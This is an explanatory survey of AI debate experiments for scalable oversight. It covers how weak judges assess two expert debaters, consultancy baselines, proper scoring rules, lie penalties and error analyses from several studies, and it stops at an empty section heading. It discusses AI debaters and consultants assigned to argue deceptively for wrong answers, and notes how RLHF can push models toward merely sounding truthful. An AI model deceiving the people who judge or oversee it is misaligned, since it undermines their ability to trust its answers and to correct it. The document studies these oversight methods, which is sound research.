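# Judge design, training and verification aids in AI debate experiments

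## How a debate experiment works and what the judge does

A debate experiment tests whether a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge can find the right answer to a question by reading the arguments of two debaters who have that knowledge. The debaters argue for opposing answers, and the judge chooses one. Debaters and judges may be people or language models. The experimenter knows the correct answers and can therefore measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

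Debate experiments put a weak judge over stronger advisers because of how developers train AI systems. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained towards the outputs they prefer. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the model knows more than its raters, they can only reward what sounds true to them, so the training pushes the model towards sounding truthful. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy, with two equally capable AI systems arguing in front of a human who knows less than either. The human cannot check a false claim, but the opponent can, and gains by exposing it. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also needs a judge who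 notices the refutation, so the design of the judge matters.

Nobody can yet test debate on systems that surpass people at everything, so experimenters create an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a short story and showed the judge only the arguments and whatever excerpts the debaters chose to quote.

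Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that hiding a text limits the judge artificially, whereas future systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, nevertheless found a practical reason to hide the text when they first tried debate without doing so. A GPT-4 judge of debates between copies of GPT-4 did worse on nine of ten standard benchmarks than a single model answering without a debate. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debaters. A judge that can work on the problem using its own knowledge can disregard the transcript, and then the experiment measures very little about debate.

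Judge accuracy under debate is hard to interpret by itself, because any well-informed adviser might have helped the judge just as much. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced a comparison condition called consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge questions the consultant and decides whether to believe it. The consultant gets twice the space of a single debater, so the judge can get as much argument per round as in a debate. A judge who believed every consultant, or none, would score 50%. To do better, the judge has to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones or have a good hunch about the story.

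Consultancy is meant as a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert addresses a rater who cannot tell true from false. It may be too pessimistic. Kenton and colleagues, who also tried letting the consultant choose its own side, think that a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat. This caution applies to every figure for the debate advantage, which is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under consultancy, in percentage points.

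### One question, followed through

Most of the experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Crowdworkers read a long text and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other workers answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some after only 45 seconds with the text. They also named the wrong answer they found most tempting, called the "best distractor".

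Debate researchers use the science-fiction stories in the set, which come from Project Gutenberg and are roughly 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The plots are invented, so general knowledge helps the judge little. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every unhurried reader answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the hurried readers got it right. They also required that the answer depend on a fair amount of context and that the question's writer and the later readers agree on it. The remaining questions are hard to guess and have clear answers. The experimenters then cut the four options to two: the gold label (the answer the dataset records as correct) and the best distractor.

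One of their questions asks who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answer options, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie, and the two go on a hike. In the correct answer, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In the wrong answer, they walk through the hills behind the college while Eddie teaches her about isotopes.

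Two copies of a language model can read the whole story, and each gets one answer to defend. They write their opening arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's. Debater A, who defends the correct answer, quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby, a line about hiking and searching for most of the morning, and the suggestion that the characters eat their sandwiches and go home. Debater B quotes Eddie's long explanation of how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive inside an atomic pile.

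At this point the judge has evidence for both answers. In the second round Debater A replies that Eddie gives his explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. Debater B insists that the hike was also a lesson and quotes more of the same explanation. In the third round Debater A returns to the timing. Debater B calls this too narrow and argues that Teena goes on learning throughout the story, but no longer defends the claim that the lesson took place on the hike.

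The judge now has to choose. Software has marked the quotations that appear word for word in the story, but a match shows only that Eddie spoke those words, not where he was at the time. The judge has to infer his location from the mother's presence in Debater A's quotation and from Debater B's failure to place the conversation anywhere else.

If Debater B had been a lone consultant, the judge would have read a fluent case with real quotations and would have had to think to ask where the conversation took place. Khan and colleagues chose this transcript because a single consultant could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

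### The two studies behind most of the evidence

Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could find, who in 2023 were people. Their 19 participants, all New York University employees at the time, took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with long training in Jewish legal argument. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, all with human judges. These were 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human debaters and advisers, then 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in those roles.

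A judge began each session by reading the question and stating a probability for each answer. After the opening statements, the judge could write comments or questions, revise the probabilities, and either accept a small penalty for another round or stop and submit the current probabilities as the verdict. Debaters had 750 characters a turn and could use at most 250 of them for quotations.

With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. With GPT-4 as adviser, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that chance could easily explain. The human result is less secure than it looks, because its p-value is 0.04 and the team did not run the two conditions side by side. The team devised consultancy only in June 2023,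 and the set of debaters changed over the months.

Khan and colleagues instead used language models for all the debaters and consultants. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model call picked the one most likely to persuade a judge (best-of-16 sampling). Every session ran for three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so the whole transcript was limited to 900 words in either condition.

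The team recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 of them as judges after a trial period. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time under debate and 78% under consultancy. Language-model judges scored 76% under debate and 54% under consultancy. When judges answered without seeing any arguments, people scored 60% and models 48%.

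| Study | Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | −2 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Language models | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

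Model judges in the second study have the largest debate advantage in the table, although they were the least accurate judges under debate in that study. They did 12 points worse than people under debate and 24 points worse under consultancy, which widened the gap between the two conditions. A bigger debate advantage can therefore mean that a lone adviser easily misleads the judge.

The −2 is also partly due to the consultancy results. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges rejected the wrong answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 consultants argued for it, whereas dishonest human consultants succeeded in 40% of cases. Consultancy looked safe because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and about a third of its quotations in debates repeated earlier ones.

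Weak models cannot fully explain the disagreement, however. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4, without selecting among drafts, and debate still outperformed consultancy. The two studies differed in their prompts, judges and fixed number of rounds, and 163 AI sessions is a small sample from which to conclude that there is no effect. Any of these could account for the different results.

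Newer models have superseded every model in these two studies. Michael and colleagues used a mid-2023 version of GPT-4 for their AI debaters. Khan and colleagues worked between November 2023 and January 2024, using GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and other models from that period. The 76% is a measure of what a model judge could do then, not an estimate for a current one. The results with human debaters and human judges do not become outdated in the same way.

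### Judges with no help and judges with the full text

Whether 76% is a good accuracy depends on what the judge would have scored without the debate and what a reader of the full story could score. Khan and colleagues measure both. Their naive judge sees only the question and the two answers. Their expert judge also sees the full text and answers without a debate. Kenton and colleagues use the same two baselines, which they call "QA without article" and "QA with article".

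The naive judge also helps check whether a judge model can answer from memory. The stories are in the public domain, so a language model may have seen them in training, which could remove the information asymmetry. The judge models of early 2024 scored 48% as naive judges, about chance, which is evidence that they were not answering from memory. Experimenters have to repeat the check for each new judge model.

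With both baselines in hand, one can express a protocol's result as the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a related problem:

PGR = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

A PGR of 0% means that the judge did no better with the arguments than by guessing from the question alone, and a PGR of 100% means that the judge did as well as someone who had read the story. Khan and colleagues report a PGR of about 60% for debate with model judges on a single set of 400 questions.

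All three accuracies have to come from the same questions, because some batches are easier to guess than others. The human scores from the same study don't meet this requirement. The 60% for people without arguments comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, while the 88% comes from the main 47, and the team ran no human expert judge. It instead cites the 89% that Pang and colleagues found for people with access to the text, on a slightly less strict selection of questions.

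The 154 human debates of Michael and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much of the gap between naive and perfect accuracy debate closed. The study had no naive condition, but judges stated their probabilities before reading any argument. In 91% of debates these lay between 45% and 55%, so 50% is a reasonable estimate of naive accuracy. To estimate the ceiling, the team used ratings from the debaters, who knew the stories and judged after each debate whether the official answer was really correct. These ratings implied that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Accuracy with debate was 84%, so debate closed (84 − 50) ÷ (92.5 − 50) = 34 ÷ 42.5, or 80%, of the gap. Because the floor is assumed and the ceiling is estimated, this result is accurate to within several percentage points at best.

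### The choices an experimenter makes about the judge

The two studies hold the task nearly constant and still treat their judges quite differently. An experimenter has to settle the following:

- Who judges: Michael and colleagues drew judges from the same pool as their debaters, while Khan and colleagues hired outsiders and also used four language models.
- Incentives: both studies paid their judges by the hour, but one also ranked them on a leaderboard by a score that rewarded honest probabilities and charged for extra rounds.
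- The right to question: in a static protocol the judge reads a finished transcript, and in an interactive one the judge can speak between rounds and sometimes decide when to stop.
- Evidence checks: the experimenter can have software confirm the debaters' quotations, or leave the judge to take them on trust.
- The prompt: a model judge works from written instructions, which may tell it to distrust unconfirmed quotations or to reason in writing before it answers.
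- Training: people can practise on questions with known answers, and a model can receive solved examples in its prompt or further training on past debates.
- The form of the verdict: a judge may simply name an answer or may attach a probability to it, as the human judges did in both studies.

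## Theory: scoring rules and when a judge should stop the debate

Asking a judge for a probability as well as an answer shows how much doubt remains, provided the judge has a reason to report it honestly. The obvious scoring rule, in which the score is the probability the judge placed on the correct answer, rewards exaggeration instead. A judge who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70%, and 0.70 from reporting 100%. Under this rule, a judge who thinks one answer is even slightly more likely than the other should report 100%.

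A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot raise their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The idea came from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly.

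### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier's solution was the quadratic rule. The forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the judge believes an answer with probability q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The judge's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. A judge who believes 70% but reports 90% worsens their expected score by 0.2², or 0.04.

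Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. In base 2 a certain and correct judge scores 0, a judge who gave the correct answer 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. The expected score of a judge who believes q and reports p is q log2 p + (1 − q) log2(1 − p). Subtracting this from the expected score of an honest report gives the loss from misreporting:

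q log2(q/p) + (1 − q) log2((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, weighted by the judge's real beliefs, of the logarithm of the ratio of believed to reported probability for each answer. A judge who overstates one answer's probability must understate the other's, and on average the harm outweighs the gain. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of x never exceeds x − 1. If x is the ratio of reported to believed probability, the average of its logarithm over the two answers is at most p + (1 − p) − 1, which is zero. The average gain from misreporting is therefore never positive, and it is zero only if the report is honest.

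A judge who believes 70% but reports 90% lowers their expected score from −0.88 to −1.10, which is worse than the −1 they would get by reporting 50%.

The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the quadratic rule, whose worst possible penalty is 1. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer scores −6.6, and one who assigns it 100% scores minus infinity.

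### The price of another round

Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule and added a charge for length:

judge's score = log2(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × t,

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who reports 50/50 at once and stops scores −1. This is a useful benchmark, because only the debates between people beat it, with an average score of −0.89. In the other three conditions the average judge would have done better to flip a coin at the start.

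The charge does not change the judge's incentive to report honestly at the end. The judge has already incurred it by then, whatever the report, so it cancels in the subtraction above. It does affect when the judge should stop, which the team wanted because debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually quote the whole story, leaving no gap in knowledge to study.

What a judge can expect from stopping depends on confidence:

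| Confidence in the favoured answer | Expected score on stopping, before charges |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 58% | −0.98 |
| 90% | −0.47 |
| 92% | −0.40 |
| 98% | −0.14 |

Suppose a judge is 90% confident in one answer. The judge thinks another round has a 0.8 probability of confirming that answer, which would raise confidence to 98%, and a 0.2 probability of producing a good rebuttal, which would cut it to 58%. These possibilities must average out at 90%, because a judge who expected to be surer after the next round ought to be surer already. The expected score after the round is 0.8 × (−0.14) + 0.2 × (−0.98), or about −0.31, compared with −0.47 now. The gain of 0.16 exceeds the 0.05 penalty for another round, so the judge should ask for one. If anything, this understates the round's value, since a judge who lands at 58% can request further rounds.

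Michael and colleagues justified the 0.05 penalty more simply, reasoning that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if confidence rose by only two points. The table seems to support this, since the expected score improves by about 0.07, from −0.47 to −0.40. However, almost all of that improvement comes from the favoured answer now looking likelier. A judge who came to believe 92% but still reported 90% would expect nearly the same score, and correcting the report adds only 0.003. The judge also can't count on confidence rising. If the round is equally likely to move it to 92% or 88%, the expected gain beforehand is 0.003, about a fifteenth of the penalty. With even chances of a move up or down from 90%, the move has to be about 7.5 points to offset the penalty, which is therefore a good deal steeper than the two-point argument suggests.

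All this assumes that the judge maximises the expected score and that reading takes no effort, neither of which is quite true of people. If the effort of reading another round feels as bad as losing 0.12 points, the judge in the example should stop. Michael and colleagues suspect that this uncounted effort is one reason their judges often ended debates too early.

The calculation also works only if the judge can guess what the next round might bring. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which the judge can't. One debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge may think the matter settled. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports would have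 put almost no value on another round, and no scoring rule can correct for a consideration the judge hasn't imagined.

In Irving and colleagues' version, the debate ends when a debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready. This leaves the decision with someone who knows which arguments remain, but a debater who loses nothing by continuing has little reason to resign. A penalty for continuing would give debaters a reason, but Michael and colleagues decided against one because a debater who expected to lose might then make worse arguments to end the debate sooner. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the judge's opinion still switches sides over the last statements, the debate has not settled the question.

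### Ranking judges on a leaderboard

A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from a judge who wants to maximise their expected score. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, so only the leaderboard gave them a reason to care about their scores. The judges were asked to maximise their average score, but a judge who wants to finish first on the leaderboard has a different aim.

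*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Honesty maximizes her expected score but makes her less likely to win the prize. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) likewise found that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards zero or one.

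People act on this. In 2017, the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest to predict American college basketball results. The winner said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

It is uncertain how much this matters for a debate leaderboard. Averaging over many debates makes overstating confidence riskier, and the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes confident verdicts that turn out wrong. But among judges who have made no mistakes, the one who reports the highest confidence ranks first, because a correct verdict scores −0.01 at 99% confidence and −0.15 at 90%. The judges in the study were overconfident when they reported 90% or more. Either competition for first place or ordinary overconfidence would produce that pattern.

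The ranking can also mislead when judges took part in different debates, because one judge may have a better average only from drawing easier questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. Forecasters sometimes adjust for difficulty by measuring each score against that of a reference forecast, but the adjusted scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper.

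The ranking can also depend on which proper rule the experimenter picks. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 70% and two forecasters report 90% and 51%. The second forecaster has the better expected score under the quadratic rule, but the first does under the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a competition cannot make honesty strictly best in every case if it always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well as the honest one. They instead propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and that chance rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. Since forecasters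 cannot influence each other's scores, they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected scores, which honest reporting does. The lottery adapts a payment scheme from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which sets each forecaster's payment relative to the average payment to the others.

The lottery needs a score with a minimum and a maximum, so it would work with the quadratic rule but not the logarithmic rule. In an interactive protocol, each judge conducts a separate debate, and some would get easier questions than others. Judges would still have an incentive to be honest, but the lottery would no longer reliably favour the most accurate one. An experimenter who mainly wants honest probabilities can drop the ranking and pay each judge according to their own quadratic score, which rewards honesty directly, at least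 for judges who care about their expected earnings.

### Punishing lies or reporting probabilities

Besides a scoring rule for expressing beliefs, the judge needs to know what to do when one debater exposes a false statement by the other. Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. One demonstrated flaw is enough to lose, however good the debater's other points are. A short debate can therefore replace a long one, because the opponent needs to attack only the weakest claim. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, debaters would state their confidence in each point, and a weak point would count as a flaw only if the debater had overstated it.

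Michael and colleagues dropped this rule. They asked their judges for the probability that each answer was the one the question's writer had marked as correct, and let them decide what a lie proved. The team noted that debaters defending the right answer sometimes misread the story and that judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. At least one debater with the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

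Suppose that, based on the rest of the debate, the judge thinks Debater A's answer is 80% likely to be right, odds of 4 to 1. Debater B then exposes a false statement by A. If debaters with wrong answers get caught this way ten times as often as debaters with right ones, the odds become 4 to 10, and the probability that A's answer is right drops to 29%. If they get caught only twice as often, the odds become 4 to 2 and the probability is still 67%, so a judge who automatically voted against A would choose the less likely answer. If debaters with right answers never made false statements, the probability would drop to zero and the two instructions would agree.

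The rule therefore suits the setting Irving and colleagues had in mind, where very strong debaters choose their own answers and may agree. No debater has to defend a falsehood, and the verdict is used to train the debaters, so a harsh penalty teaches them to avoid claims that an opponent can refute. An experiment with assigned answers and fallible debaters aims to measure whether the judge can find the truth, so the probability report makes more sense there. Michael and colleagues expect the norm against exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. Their judges usually ruled strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie, without being told to.

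An experimenter should not ask a judge to use the same number both to report a probability and to punish a lie. A judge who thinks A's answer is 67% likely to be correct but reports 1% to punish A for lying has an expected logarithmic score of −4.4, compared with −0.92 for reporting 67%. The judge could instead report an honest probability and record the lie separately, as a deduction from the debater's reward.

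Scoring debaters on the judge's probabilities also discourages some reckless lies without any special penalty. Irving and colleagues observe that if debaters can only win or lose, one who is behind has reason to gamble, perhaps by lying, and they suggest graded scores to prevent this. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Under this score, a claim that is equally likely to move the judge from 50% to 90% or to 10% lowers the debater's expected score from −1 to −1.74. A lie that works often enough would still raise the expected score.

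Punishing lies also requires a way to recognise them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim is false, so a debater who sincerely defends a wrong answer isn't lying. The judge sees the statement but not the belief behind it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a narrower penalty, based on cross-examination, a variant of debate by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether some proposition is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the opponent is penalised for contradicting it. The judge only has to notice that two statements conflict, without knowing which is true. A confused but honest debater could still be penalised.

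## Records of judges' mistakes and what better judging could fix

Judges still get some debates wrong even when they have every reason to be honest and careful. Michael et al. and Khan et al. each reviewed their human judges' wrong verdicts and labelled the mistakes that seemed to have caused them. Their counts allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy an experimenter could gain by improving the judge alone.

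In one debate from the first study, the judge made such a mistake by overlooking part of a quotation. The debaters disagreed about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A gave the correct answer, that he wanted a scapegoat, and quoted a line about the arrest of two Cuban agents and the discovery of a small-arms cache. Debater B said he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge complained that A's evidence never mentioned arms and put 70% on B. A pointed to the quotation, and the judge admitted the oversight and moved to 60% for A. After a third round the judge was 99% sure of A and ended the debate.

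If the judge had stopped after the opening statements, the verdict would have been wrong for at least two reasons. The judge would have overlooked a quotation and ended the debate too soon. A coder might have added that A should have explained the quotation better. Both teams therefore allowed several labels per verdict, so the percentages in their tables add up to more than 100.

### The two error tables

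In the study by Michael and colleagues, four of the seven authors did the coding, and all four had also debated and judged. They coded only the sessions with human advisers. The team also had feedback forms that participants filled in after learning the correct answer. On these, judges explained why they had been right or wrong, and debaters rated the judge's reasoning. The published percentages are consistent with 24 misjudged debates and 25 misjudged consultancies, so each debate accounts for about four percentage points in the first column below.

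Khan and colleagues' judges gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, getting 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies wrong. Those percentages are consistent with 57 wrong verdicts in debates and 104 in consultancies. The team read the transcripts, the judges' written explanations and the relevant parts of the stories.

The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts that received each label. A dash means the team did not use the label for that condition.

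| Label | Michael and colleagues, debates | Michael and colleagues, consultancies | Khan and colleagues, debates | Khan and colleagues, consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | | | | |
| Inattentive | 38 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| Misled by intuition | 29 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Ended after one round | 25 | 8 | – | – |
| Misread the question | 17 | 4 | – | – |
| Decided on superficial behaviour | 13 | 8 | – | – |
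| Ended right after switching sides | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Swayed by rhetoric | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| Could not extract key evidence | – | 52 | – | 74 |
| Too trusting | – | – | – | 14 |
| Invalid logic | – | – | 2 | 4 |
| Chose the wrong answer by accident | – | – | 4 | 3 |
| **Honest debater or consultant** | | | | |
| Used evidence poorly | 46 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
| Did not answer the opponent | 21 | 0 | 26 | – |
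| Said something false and was exposed | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Did not address the judge's concern | – | – | 5 | 3 |
| Used unverified quotations | – | – | 0 | 3 |
| Debate hard to follow | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| **Question** | | | | |
| Bad question | 13 | 4 | – | – |
| Turned on slight differences in meaning | 8 | 0 | – | – |
| Correct answer only implied | 4 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Hard to demonstrate with quotations | – | – | 26 | 5 |

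In debates, both teams most often blamed judges' mistakes on the honest debater's use of evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the debater had often left out a quotation from the story that would have proved the right answer or refuted the opponent, and a more attentive judge can't make up for evidence that nobody presented. Other debaters wasted space repeating old quotations.

In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Both teams count this as a judge error, though the format is at least as much to blame. If a judge asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none, an honest consultant may have none to give, or a dishonest one may be hiding it. In the static consultancies run by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge only read the result, so some of the 74%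 reflects the model's poor questions.

The two tables differ most on intuition, which accounts for 29% of wrong debates in one and 5% in the other. The definitions differ slightly. Michael and colleagues used the label when a dishonest debater played to a judge's false intuition, and Khan and colleagues used it when a judge relied on a wrong intuition or prior belief. The judges and debaters were also different, so the gap may reflect how people judged, how the authors coded the debates, or both.

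### How much accuracy is at stake

The most that removing one kind of mistake could add to judge accuracy is

share of all verdicts that were wrong × share of wrong verdicts with that label.

For inattention in the debates of Khan and colleagues, this comes to 12% × 25%, or 3 percentage points. For Michael and colleagues, it is 16% × 38%, or about 6 points. The same calculation gives the following limits for other mistakes, in percentage points:

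| Mistake removed from debates | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge inattentive | 6 | 3 |
| Judge misled by intuition | 5 | 1 |
| Judge ended after one round | 4 | – |
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 7 | 8 |

These limits cannot be added together, because one wrong verdict can involve several judge errors. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, the shares of wrong verdicts involving each of the four judge errors sum to 36%, so eliminating all four errors would raise accuracy by at most about 4 points, even if no two occurred in the same debate. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the shares sum to 138%, so some wrong verdicts must have involved more than one error. Between 9 and 24 of the 24 wrongly judged debates involved a judge error, so the most that flawless judging could add is somewhere between 6 and 16 points.

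The real gains would almost certainly be smaller. Debates that were judged wrongly had an average of 2.4 labels in the first study and 1.8 in the second, which means many inattentive judges had also heard a badly argued case or faced an awkward question. Some would still have chosen the wrong answer if they had paid attention. If half would have, the gain from perfect attention drops to 3 points in the first study and 1.5 in the second. The true fraction is unknown because neither team published how often labels occurred together.

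Flawed questions lower the limit further. Michael and colleagues labelled a question bad only if it rested on a false assumption or its official answer was plainly wrong. Three of the 24 wrong debates had such questions. In another 10% of debates, debaters rated the official answer as no better than its rival. Even a perfect judge could only guess in those debates, and some of the resulting wrong verdicts probably appear in the table as failures of attention or intuition, although no training could have prevented them. The team puts the ceiling for a perfect judge at 92.5%, so flawless judging and debating together would add only 8.5 points, not the 16 points above.

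Two other results suggest that judges may matter more than the labels imply. The better half of the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues each got at least 90% of human debates right, though some of them may only have had easier debates. And when Khan and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts on each question, accuracy under debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. That gain of 7 to 10 points is about twice what fixing every judge error in their table would give. Combining verdicts may have compensated for weak debaters as well as careless judges, and the team leaves open which mattered more. If careless judges mattered more, the coders attributed too many errors to the debaters.

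If judges paid closer attention, debate's advantage would change little, because judges in consultancies would benefit too. By the same calculation, closer attention could raise consultancy accuracy by up to 5 points in the first study and 2 in the second, compared with 6 and 3 for debate. Getting the key evidence out of dishonest consultants could raise consultancy accuracy far more, by up to 14 points in the first study and 16 in the second, enough to turn debate's 10-point advantage into a deficit. Judges are unlikely to manage this every time against a consultant determined to hide the evidence, but even partial success would shrink the advantage without making debate any less accurate.

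### Hindsight and unexamined verdicts

The coders knew the right answer when they read the transcripts, which can make a correct argument look obvious. Michael and colleagues called a judge inattentive for missing a "clear" argument, but a coder who found the same argument obscure would have blamed the debater. Neither error analysis reports how often independent coders agreed, and in both studies the coders were testing a method they hoped would work. Blaming the honest debater supports the optimistic conclusion that accuracy will rise as debaters improve, although Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

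A more basic problem is that both teams coded only wrong verdicts. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment stopped after one round in 25% of the debates they judged wrongly, but the error table doesn't show how often they did so in the 130 or so they judged correctly. If that figure was also 25%, stopping early did not make mistakes more likely. Requiring a second round, one of the team's suggested remedies, might then achieve nothing, or might give a dishonest debater time to change a correct judge's mind. The limits calculated above leave out any new mistakes a remedy might cause.

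Judges can also reach the correct verdict despite judging badly. The judge in the Pashkov debate overlooked a crucial quotation but recovered in time, so the case does not appear in the table. Other judges may have been right only because the dishonest debater argued badly. Michael and colleagues say such cases are hard to find, because a coder would have to invent a better dishonest argument and guess whether the judge would have fallen for it.

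Recording what judges believe before a debate shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded the prior beliefs of 507 people, each assigned to one of several forms of debate or to consultancy. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in basic debate and went from 51% to 49% in consultancy. Part of the rise may be chance, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group.

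Even after the debate, 42% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 12% and 16% in the two story-based studies. Judges of the stories had almost no opinion beforehand, so the 5% and 29% attributed to intuition may greatly understate how much it misleads judges on subjects they already have views about. The comparison is loose because debaters in the newer study had no hidden text to quote from and only 100 words a turn.

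Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges, giving them a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged, debate barely changed overall accuracy, but it raised accuracy from 91% to 93% among judges given the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% among those given the false one. A table of wrong verdicts would have included the second group's mistakes without showing that some of those judges had been right before the debate.

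Reviewing correct verdicts as well as mistaken ones can show when a judge was right without having checked anything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, which could see the problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. For the programming problems, they reviewed about 20 transcripts each of right solutions accepted, right solutions rejected, wrong solutions accepted and wrong solutions rejected.

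One of the judges, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, had checked the solution independently in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer. When a critic was added, the figure fell to 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A judge that does this is right only when the critic is. Its overall performance hardly changed, so its error rate alone would not have revealed the problem. In the three pairings of models where debate improved performance, judges had checked the solution in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate.

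## Experiments with human judges: recruitment, pay and practice

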